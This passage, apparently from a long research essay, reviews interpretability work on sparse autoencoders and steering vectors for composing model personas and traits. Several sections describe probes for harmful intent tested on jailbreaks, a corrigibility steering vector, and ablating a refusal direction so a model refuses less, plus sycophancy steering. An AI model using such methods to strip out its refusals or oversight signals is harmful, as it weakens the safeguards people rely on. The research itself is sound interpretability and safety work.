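Using the merged feature lowers the sparsity penalty, whether that penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths, so the SAE learns to keep "sarcastic" inactive in film reviews. The feature works normally everywhere else, and a researcher who reads the examples that activate it most strongly would see nothing wrong.

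Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the two directions and switched the general feature off in those cases. They then found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using words' first letters as the general concept. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed weakly along the "starts with S" direction (a cosine of 0.12), but it activated about five times as strongly as the general feature, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect once they had removed its S component.

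"A is for Absorption" reports feature absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. In absorption, the feature for a general concept fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature already represents that concept there. The paper tested spelling rather than character traits, but absorption only requires that one concept always implies another, as a sarcastic film review implies sarcasm.

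If a persona is always sarcastic and talks about films half the time, monitoring only the "sarcastic" feature would miss half of the sarcasm. Setting that feature to zero would leave the sarcasm about films unchanged. Steering is less affected because, in the artificial experiment, the general feature kept the correct decoder direction, so adding that direction would still add sarcasm. However, adding both features at their usual strengths would give 2s + f, which has twice the intended sarcasm.

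### What the reconstruction leaves out

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in activations. A persona's difference-in-means vector is the difference between average reconstructions plus the difference between average errors. Averaging over thousands of tokens removes random error almost entirely, but any error that is consistent across the captain's tokens stays in his vector, where no list of features can account for it.

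Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is systematic. Using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they predicted each token's error vector from its original activation with linear regression. This typically accounted for about half of the error, ranging from 15 to 72 percent depending on the SAE. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. A trait direction inside one of those subspaces would be easy to find by averaging but nearly absent from the dictionary.

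The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes when the number of active features per token was fixed. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. The unpredictable part increased the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. If part of the captain is in the unpredictable error, a larger dictionary may not capture it. Engels and colleagues did not study traits or roles, so it is unknown how much of a persona is in the error.

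### Concepts that are not single directions

The captain is about sixty, and his age may not correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that ages, temperatures, days of the week and colors trace smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually.

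An SAE can represent a curve in two ways. A few features can span the space that contains the curve, all active at every point in varying amounts. Alternatively, many features can each cover a short stretch, such as ages from 55 to 65. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs use an untidy mixture of the two. They argue that this makes steering with one feature unreliable, because the feature's direction fits only a short stretch of the curve and pushing hard in that direction moves the activation off the curve. Making the captain older could require several features, in proportions that depend on how old he already is.

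Covering curves this way could also use up a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to spend N features. One more feature can go to a rare concept that has none, or cover a common curve more finely. Let α measure how quickly concepts become rarer down the frequency ranking, and β how quickly the loss on a curve falls as it receives more features. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct concepts that the SAE discovers grows as

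D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. When the artificial concepts varied in strength as well as in position on the manifold, SAEs stopped adding features after about two per dimension. Traits such as gruffness do vary in strength. The researchers also found that SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had few features pointing in nearly identical directions, whereas SAEs that covered a curve finely would have such features.

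### Different starting points, different features

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired features across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder cosines were both at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42 percent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 percent.

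SAEs trained from different random seeds shared fewer features when their dictionaries were larger, and more when they were trained for longer. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other SAEs. Many of these features had clear, accurate explanations, so a label that makes sense is weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

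A larger study of seeds found features to be more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, whereas Paulo and Belrose's main results came from the output of feedforward layers. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, though most features were either in nearly all of the SAEs or in almost none. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, punctuation and capitalization, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and prediction. A feature for gruff speech would probably be stable, since it would cover many words and topics, but neither study tested traits.

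The unstable features also covered much the same subspace from seed to seed, although their individual directions differed. Two SAEs could therefore reconstruct the less stable parts of the captain about equally well using different lists of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that good functional scores do not guarantee reproducible features, so anyone who publishes a list of persona features should repeat the analysis with another seed.

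### Can twenty features replace a dense direction?

The most direct evidence on whether these flaws matter in practice comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a model's activations. An ordinary, dense probe can use every dimension of the residual stream, while a sparse SAE probe can use only a few features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The test prompts came from other datasets. Some were types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training set. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request for synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

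| Probe | Training data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| About 20 SAE features | Good | Clearly worse |
| 1 SAE feature | Poor | Much worse than dense |

A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction, with every feature available, also did worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. So the loss came partly from information the dictionary leaves out, and using more of its features wouldn't have fully recovered it. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

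Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dense probe combines many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. Harmful intent is a property of the user, not of the model's character, but like a character trait it is abstract and appears across many topics. A captain persona built from 20 features and fitted to arithmetic lessons could likewise weaken in the conversation about dinosaurs.

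Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of classification tasks, and matched the apparent successes of SAE probes with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for such tasks. Probes only read activations, so these results provide little evidence about whether a few features can steer a model.

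### Nested dictionaries

The main attempt to fix absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, described in *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. If the smallest dictionary contains "sarcastic" but nothing about film reviews, the "sarcastic" feature has to be active in sarcastic film reviews too, because that dictionary has no narrower feature to replace it. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and a small story-writing model, this reduced absorption and made it easier to erase a chosen concept, but reconstruction was slightly worse.

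When dictionaries are nested, a small inner dictionary may lack room for two correlated concepts and blend them into one feature. This is called feature hedging. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* reports that hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions in toy models, so the design has to balance them. For the captain, absorption would hide gruffness inside narrower features, while hedging might combine it with seafaring in one feature.

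Nested dictionaries, such as Matryoshka SAEs, also seem less reproducible. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAE designs on Pythia 160M with about 32 active features per token. On its main score for consistency between seeds, Matryoshka SAEs reached 0.71, TopK SAEs 0.84 and ordinary ReLU SAEs 0.90. Choosing a nested dictionary to get more general features may therefore mean accepting less stable ones.

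Gemma Scope 2 is Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. It uses nested training, which Google DeepMind (2025) credits with fixing certain flaws of the original Gemma Scope. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also describes SAEs fine-tuned for the chat models on replies that those models wrote to user prompts. This addresses the lack of chat data that Smith and colleagues had identified. However, training also penalizes features that are active very often. A feature for the default assistant might be active on nearly every token of those replies, so the penalty could discourage the feature that a study of that persona would look for.

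### Does a larger dictionary shorten the list?

Leask and colleagues found that a larger dictionary described single tokens more accurately with about the same number of active features. With the sparsity penalty fixed, an average of 42 features were active per token in a dictionary of 3,072 and 44 in one of 98,304, while reconstruction error fell by 40 percent.

A persona's vector is an average over many topics, and there splitting makes the list longer. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature with exactly the gruffness direction g. A larger dictionary has only narrow versions, such as gruff greetings and gruff warnings. Let each have a cosine of 0.7 with g, and let the parts specific to each situation be perpendicular to one another. The best weighted sum of the narrow features then captures this much of g:

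| Narrow features used | Share of squared length |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |

Twenty entries have replaced one here, whereas if the larger dictionary keeps a general gruffness feature that fails to activate on some gruff text, as in absorption, that feature alone still reconstructs g. A search over decoder directions would find it, but a list of the features active on the captain's tokens would be long and include many narrow ones.

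Templeton and colleagues found features for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and Albert Einstein, so a large dictionary may describe a character who is common in the training text with one feature where a small dictionary needs several. But a feature that is active on descriptions of Einstein need not be active when the model speaks as him.

A larger dictionary would therefore most likely give a longer, more specific list of features that better fits a persona improvised from a prompt, like the captain. This prediction is based on work about cities, spelling and scientists. Studies of traits have tended to use a single dictionary. For example, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) used one pretrained SAE for a version of Llama 8B. No published audit appears to measure traits or personas across dictionary sizes.

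Gemma Scope 2 makes it feasible to test how dictionary size affects the reconstruction of a persona. At four layers of each model, it has residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, some of them repeated with different seeds. Researchers could compute the captain persona's vector once and, for each dictionary size, plot reconstruction error against the number of features used. They would need a baseline of random directions at every size, because larger dictionaries also produce better matches by chance.

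## Whether trait and role directions add up

A short list of features can describe the captain only if a character is roughly a sum of parts. Researchers can check this without a dictionary by adding dense directions for whole traits and roles. If adding a full gruffness vector to a full seafaring vector doesn't produce a gruff sailor, replacing each vector with a few features is unlikely to help.

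### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues computed role vectors for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model fully took on the role, showed some of the role but still called itself an AI, or did neither. The researchers averaged the first two groups separately and kept any group with at least ten responses, so a role such as robot could have two vectors. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

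They then subtracted the mean of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular axes and ranks them by how much variance each explains. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance between role vectors, which have several thousand dimensions. In ordinary chats, the same components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations.

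The first component runs from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. Lu and colleagues interpret it as measuring how closely a role resembles the default Assistant. The Assistant's average lay very close to one end of this component but well inside the range on each of the next nine. Roles fell in similar positions along the first component in every model, with correlations above 0.92. Later components are less consistent across models. The second separates collective characters (hive, swarm) from individual ones (teenager, amateur) in Qwen and Llama, but informal roles from systematic ones in Gemma.

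For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler vector, the Assistant Axis, which is the default Assistant's average minus the average of the fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They tested it on 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually adopt while still calling themselves an AI. A small push away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim to be the lawyer. A larger push produced a mystical, theatrical speaker instead. Even along a single axis, then, a stronger push can change the kind of character and not just its degree. (Activation capping, a later use of the same axis, intervenes only when activations leave a normal range.)

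### What the average and the missing 30 percent hide

A role vector averages over every token of every response, so it loses how a trait varies with the situation. Suppose two captains each teach a child who gets half the answers right. The first captain is gruff at strength 2 when the child is wrong and not gruff at all when the child is right. The second is gruff at strength 1 all the time. Both have the same average gruffness, although the first is a much better teacher.

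The 30 percent of variance outside the retained components may contain most of what separates similar roles. For example, the vectors for a pirate and a sea captain could each have length 1, with 70 percent of each squared length inside the retained components. If the two vectors are identical there and their remainders are perpendicular, their cosine is 0.7 and they differ only in the discarded part. The retained components would then separate dissimilar roles, such as a ghost and a consultant, but not these two.

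The components also depend on the analysis's inputs. The list of roles, which a language model helped write, includes hive, swarm and egregore (a kind of group mind). Without these roles, the collective axis might not have been the second component. Including both full and partial versions of a role adds variation in whether the model calls itself an AI, which is close to what the first component measures. But the role list doesn't fully explain that component. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

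None of this tests whether trait and role directions add up, because all the roles could lie near a few axes even if the midpoint between pirate and teacher matched no recognizable character.

### Two traits that add

The clearest positive result comes from *PERSONA*, in which Feng and colleagues extracted ten dense vectors, one for each end of the Big Five traits. They added the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" separately and together, each at strength 1, and had a judge model rate the responses from 0 to 100. They also tracked "careless", a trait they had not tried to induce, because its vector overlaps with the one for "nervous". The predicted row below adds the two separate changes to the unsteered score:

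| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, predicted | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, measured | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The interaction terms are −0.3, −0.6 and 0. Even the unwanted carelessness is the sum of the separate effects, so someone who knew those effects could have predicted and corrected for it.

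But this is only one pair, and Feng and colleagues chose it because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The strength was moderate, about half the level that brings "nervous" close to its ceiling. Other pairs are far from perpendicular, with cosines of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". The paper's description of the whole set as approximately orthogonal is therefore generous.

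The earlier example of "outgoing" and "compassionate" comes from an experiment that held the "outgoing" vector at strength 1 and varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. Extraversion ratings stayed within 1.2 points of their starting value at all five layers tested, while agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 at the main layer. The judge's ratings seem sound, since they had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts on 200 responses. But because the "compassionate" vector raised agreeableness by only 13 points at the main layer, the experiment doesn't strongly test whether it disturbs extraversion.

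### 171 pairs at full strength

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers many more combinations. Its pairwise study took 19 general traits, including sarcastic, humorous, optimistic and the Big Five, and steered Qwen3-8B with every possible pair. Both vectors went in at layer 20 and at strength 2.5, the highest in the study. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the scores with each trait's best score when steered alone:

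- Constructive: both traits score at least 50, and neither is more than 20 points below its best score alone.
- Dominant: one trait scores at least 50, and the other is more than 20 points below its best.
- Destructive: both traits are more than 20 points below their best.

Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 dominant and 40 destructive, so two traits picked at random would both appear a little more than a third of the time.

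The labels are rough, since a pair qualifies as both dominant and destructive if one score falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 90 to 30. The researchers also may not have applied the thresholds exactly as stated. The published averages fit the thresholds only if, among pairs containing one trait that the model already shows by default, those that lost a trait had higher combined scores than those that kept both, which would be odd.

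More importantly, the study tests whether two traits can coexist, not whether their effects add. Suppose "humorous" and "somber" each score 25 without steering, and each vector raises its own trait to 70 and lowers the other to 0. If the effects add, both traits will score 25 + 45 − 25 = 45 when the vectors are applied together. That is 25 points below the 70 each trait reaches with its own vector alone, so the pair would count as destructive even though the effects added perfectly. Separating the two cases requires knowing how each vector, applied alone, changes the other trait's score. Feng and colleagues' table includes those scores, but the pairwise tables don't.

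### Does the strength explain the collapses?

With both vectors at 2.5, the combined push was longer than a single vector's, and too strong a push can make a model incoherent. If two vectors have equal length and cosine c, their sum is √(2 + 2c) times as long as either. Applying this to the average cosine in each group gives:

| Outcome | Mean cosine | Length of the sum, relative to one vector | Mean combined score, out of 200 |
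| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive | 0.13 | 1.50 | 106 |
| Dominant | −0.02 | 1.40 | 85 |
| Destructive | 0.24 | 1.57 | 56 |

Steering too strongly seems to explain the destructive pairs better than opposed vectors or clashing meanings do, because it can make text incoherent, and incoherent text would score low on both traits. Destructive pairs had the most similar vectors on average, so their vectors don't generally cancel each other. The published examples include angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, traits that go together easily in fiction.

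But strength cannot be the whole explanation. The combined vector was only about 5 percent longer for destructive pairs than for constructive ones. All 40 collapses came from the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. None of the other 51 pairs collapsed, although they received the same nominal strength. Differences in vector length could still explain why the two groups differed, since the researchers did not rescale the vectors to a common length, and the pairwise tables include neither lengths nor coherence scores. The study also lacks a control with random vectors of matched length.

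Comparing the two studies supports the same conclusion. Under the approximation given earlier, an interaction grows with the product of the two strengths, so raising both from 1 to 2.5 multiplies it by 6.25. That would turn Feng and colleagues' interaction of −0.6 into about −4, far smaller than a 20-point drop. Either the destructive pairs interact much more strongly than "inventive" and "nervous", or the higher strengths are outside the range where the approximation holds. Repeating the test of the 40 pairs at half strength would help distinguish between these explanations.

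A study of writing preferences comes closer to that test. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for 36 preferences, such as emojis, rhyme and sarcasm. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to get the most expression while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined pairs in four ways:

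- Orthogonalized: remove from the second vector its component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- Different layers: apply each vector at its own layer.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
- Unit norm: scale every vector to length 1, average them, and multiply by one fixed strength.

When the two preferences worked best at different layers, the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods reverted to the different-layers method, so the first three rows below include some of the same results. Changes are relative to each trait's score when that trait was steered alone.

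| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: change in expression | Qwen2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: change in expression | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonalized | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

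Excessive strength is clearly part of the problem. Vectors tuned to be coherent alone gave incoherent text together, and the unit-norm methods, which limit the total push, restored coherence. But trait expression still fell by 20 to 40 points. Some of that loss is probably dilution, because averaging n vectors gives each trait 1/n of the fixed strength. Subbiah and colleagues set that strength at twice the typical vector length, so with two traits, each was applied at about one vector length. When they tuned traits alone, they had tried strengths of up to about five times a vector's length. There may be no setting that keeps the text coherent and expresses both traits as strongly as when each was used alone.

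The captain needs more than two traits, and Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four compatible preferences on tasks such as summarizing a news story. Under every method, the preferences were expressed less strongly with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Many vectors already had weaker effects on these longer tasks than on the short questions used to extract them, so combining them isn't the only reason the scores were low.

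### Side effects without overlap

Making vectors perpendicular is a popular remedy for interference. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested it on the Big Five with 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. They steered each trait up and then down, and a judge rated all five traits from 1 to 5 each time. The difference between the two ratings measures the effect, so the largest possible effect is 4. They compared the original vectors with several adjusted versions, the strictest of which made all five exactly perpendicular. Averaging their results over the five targets gives:

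| Model and vectors | Effect on the target trait | Largest effect on another trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama, perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral, perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Steering one trait thus changed some other trait about as much as the target. Removing the overlap barely helped, and it made the writing worse. It lowered Llama's fluency score from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering toward openness, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering away from it. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the vectors move the model along a broader social axis, since raising openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism. The judge may contribute to this pattern by giving a pleasant response high marks on every desirable trait. The comparison also uses the largest of four side effects,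 which overstates the typical one.

These results show that the traits can't be controlled independently, but the effects of their vectors could still add. For example, if a gruffness vector always lowers patience by 2 points, that change can still add predictably to the effect of a teaching vector. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so their data can't be used to test whether effects add when vectors are combined.

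The angle between vectors is generally a poor guide to side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tried to predict from cosines how much steering one behavior would change others. On held-out data, raw cosines explained almost none of the variance in several tests on Gemma 3 models, and significant side effects occurred at every level of similarity. When the researchers rescaled the activation space so that its directions varied more equally, cosines explained 16 to 23 percent of the variance across three models, but this fell to between 0 and 4 percent once they removed the single largest component. Most of the cosines' predictive power therefore came from one direction that the behaviors share.

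Feng and colleagues' results show the same problem. The cosine between "nervous" and "careless" is 0.60, so if the two vectors are about equally long, adding the "nervous" vector moves the activation 60 percent as far in the "careless" direction as adding the "careless" vector does. But the "careless" vector raised the carelessness rating by 81 points, and the "nervous" vector raised it by only 8. A designer would have had to measure the captain's side effects, because the angles alone were not enough to predict them.

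### Directions for two traits at once

The experiments so far add separate vectors. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, instead extracted one vector for two traits at once and tested how much of it the traits' separate vectors could explain. This is a reconstruction test with a dictionary of two entries, chosen in advance.

Their traits are the eight functions of Jung's psychology: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extroverted form. The scheme has much weaker scientific support than the Big Five, and Zai and colleagues use it only as a set of tendencies they can score. The method has four steps:

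1. Have the model play each of more than 2,100 fictional characters and fill in a questionnaire that scores all eight functions.
2. For a single function, take the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, have the model answer five open questions as each of them, and subtract the average activations of the low group from those of the high group.
3. For a joint target, rank the characters by the sum of two scores and repeat the extraction. This gives a joint vector u₁₂ without using the single vectors u₁ and u₂.
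4. Find the weights that bring w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ closest to u₁₂, scaled to length 1, and measure the length of the residual, which is what remains unexplained.

They did this for twelve joint targets on three models, and repeated the fit with joint vectors for unrelated functions as a control. The shares in the last two columns follow from the reported residuals:

| Model | Mean residual, matching pair | Mean residual, unrelated pair | Squared length explained, matching pair | Squared length explained, unrelated pair |
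| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.77 | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 | 0.77 | 87% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.19 | 0.38 | 93% | 82% |

A random noise vector left a residual of 1.00, so chance explains almost nothing. The unrelated pairs are a stricter control because they measure how much any two functions explain just by sharing a common component. Gemma has the best fit, but its result is the least impressive because even the unrelated pair explains 82 percent.

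The fit also varied widely between targets. Introverted intuition with extroverted thinking fitted best on every model, with residuals of 0.24, 0.19 and 0.05. Introverted sensing with extroverted intuition fitted worst, with residuals of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.68, and on Gemma the intuition vector had a negative weight (−0.69), although the target was meant to have more intuition. The weights were often unequal, so adding equal amounts of each function would have given the wrong mix for many targets. For introverted feeling with extroverted thinking, Llama's weights were 0.21 and 0.80. For half of Gemma's targets, one of the two weights was 0.15 or less, so the joint vector was close to a single function's vector.

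The residuals are hard to interpret because the method could both shrink and inflate them. Ranking characters by a sum of scores favors a good fit. If activations depended linearly on the scores and the scores were roughly normally distributed, the joint vector would lie in the plane of the two single vectors, apart from sampling error. The single and joint groups may also share characters, which would improve the fit. But each group has only ten characters, and even two vectors for the same function would not match perfectly if they were extracted from different characters. Comparing such repeated extractions would show how much of the 0.38 is noise. Without that comparison, the residual could be sampling error or a real part of the joint character that neither trait contains.

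The larger gap is in the evidence about behavior. On Llama, steering with the joint vector for introverted thinking and extroverted intuition changed both questionnaire scores together, but Zai and colleagues did not steer with the reconstructed vector w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. The unexplained 16 percent might be irrelevant, or it might be necessary for changing both scores together. They also measured the steered model's questionnaire answers, not its writing. The models started with high scores, and steering a single function never raised a score by more than 10.8 points, so most of the control came from lowering scores.

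### The same trait in another character

Adding a fixed gruffness vector assumes that gruffness is the same direction whoever is speaking. Write h(gruff captain) for the average activation of a gruff captain, and similarly for the others. Addition in activation space then requires

h(gruff captain) − h(plain captain) = h(gruff assistant) − h(plain assistant)

For trait and role directions to add up, the four averages (the default assistant and another role, each with and without the trait) must form a parallelogram, like the one for "king", "queen", "men" and "women". Researchers usually extract trait vectors from the default assistant and use them as if they were the same in other roles.

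*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* tests this assumption by re-extracting trait vectors while the model plays different personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially with the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes detected the trait. A gruffness vector taken from the assistant may therefore work less well on the captain, and a monitor built from it may be least reliable when the model is furthest from its usual character.

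Interference between traits may have a similar source. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a method that extracts the Big Five vectors in sequence, training each new vector on activations already shifted by the earlier ones. At equal fluency, this produced stronger personality scores than adding separately trained vectors, and removing the sequential step significantly reduced how often the model showed all the intended traits. The most useful direction for a second trait thus seems to depend on which traits are already present.

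Sequential training is much less convenient than addition, because a vector trained to be added after "nervous" may not suit a calm character. In the extreme case, every trait would need its own vector in every role. For Lu and colleagues' lists of 240 traits and 275 roles, that would mean 66,000 trait vectors instead of 240. Because the differences between personas are consistent, it may be possible to use far fewer vectors by learning one correction per persona and applying it to all of that persona's traits.

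## Rewriting steering vectors as a few features

Adding dense trait vectors sometimes combines the traits, but nobody can look at the several thousand numbers in the captain's vector and tell which part carries his gruffness. The most direct way to turn such a vector into a short list of features is to pass it through an SAE's encoder as if it were an ordinary activation. The resulting list is usually misleading, and most later methods try to fix this.

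### Why the encoder gives the wrong list

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried the direct method on corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 290 multiple-choice questions, each once with the corrigible answer and once with the opposite answer. Subtracting the average activations at the answer letter gave a vector that steered the model. They then encoded this vector with an SAE of 16,384 features and, as a check, encoded a vector made entirely of zeros. The table combines the five most active features for each vector:

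| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for the zero vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 15471 | Not in the top five | 11.84 |

Four of the top five features are the same for both vectors, so the list mostly reflects the SAE rather than corrigibility. Vectors for six other behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, also have 4888 and 15603 as their top two features.

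The cause is the constant b in the encoder, ReLU(Eh + b). Activations share some large components whatever the text is about, and the SAE learns constants that cancel them. Suppose the shared component along one feature's direction is −10, and the feature's constant is 10. If the captain's activations average −8 along that direction and the assistant's average −10, the feature's strengths are 2 and 0, a difference of 2. Subtracting the two activations before encoding removes the shared −10, but the encoder still adds its constant, so it returns 12 instead of 2. If the captain and the assistant don't differ on another feature with the same constant, the encoder returns 10 for that feature instead of 0.

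Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, but lengthening them does not fix the problem. Multiplying the captain's vector by 5 changes the two results to 20 and 10, when the correct values are 10 and 0. Mayne and colleagues found that rescaling a steering vector to a normal length does not restore the shared components that the subtraction removed.

ReLU causes a separate problem because it cannot output negative numbers. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative set. The steering vector should reduce these features, but the SAE gives them a strength of zero. The SAE can also activate the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was active on the negative prompts but not the positive ones, so its correct weight is negative. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either set, but the encoder can activate it when the vector subtracts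 14004, because the two features point in nearly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.82).

Mayne and colleagues suggest that both descriptions might be right in different contexts. The steering vector reduces feature 14004 if an activation already contains it, and may push the activation toward feature 3517 if not. Similarly, subtracting politeness might make a courteous assistant curt but a neutral narrator insulting. If they are right, a single list of features would not describe what the vector does in every context.

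Some researchers may still use the direct method. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* describes computing mean activation differences for personality traits and decomposing them with a pretrained SAE. If the team passed the differences directly through the encoder, their feature rankings could have the same fault.

### Searching the decoder instead

One repair drops the encoder and searches for decoder directions that add up to the vector. Gradient pursuit does this greedily:

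1. Treat the whole vector as unexplained.
2. Add the feature whose direction best matches the unexplained part.
3. Adjust the weights of all the chosen features to shrink the unexplained part.
4. Repeat until the sum has k features.

This avoids the encoder's constants. It handles reductions only if the weights can be negative, and even then it may require choosing between subtracting feature 14004 and adding feature 3517.

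*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applied gradient pursuit to Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers took a refusal direction from a modified copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. They tested each reconstruction of this direction by removing it from the original model's activations and counting how often the model still refused. Removing a reconstruction made of two features reduced refusals more than removing the original direction did, and it didn't lower the model's score on a general knowledge test. The researchers interpreted both features as related to refusal, and one seemed to be more active on apologies.

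The closest fit to the refusal direction used three features, but the best overall behavior came from four. An ideal search would always fit at least as well with more features available, so this one probably missed better combinations. The researchers also doubted that the results were robust, because they had tested only 100 prompts and performance worsened with either more or fewer features.

Sycophancy was harder to rebuild. The original vector made Phi-3 Mini agree, in partly garbled text, that people should eat candy at every meal. A three-feature version typically made the model say "Yes, I agree" and then explain why the idea was bad. Its output stayed more readable at high strengths, but it steered less effectively. The researchers found no sparse combination that reproduced sycophancy steering in Gemma or Gemma 2.

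The three features also had little obvious connection with flattery. One was active on answers that were sometimes wrong, another possibly on repeated phrases, and the third after the answer to a multiple-choice question. Because the vector came from multiple-choice questions, the features may partly describe the test format. Similarly, a captain vector extracted only from arithmetic lessons could produce a list of features that describes arithmetic as much as the captain.

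### Encoding both sides before subtracting

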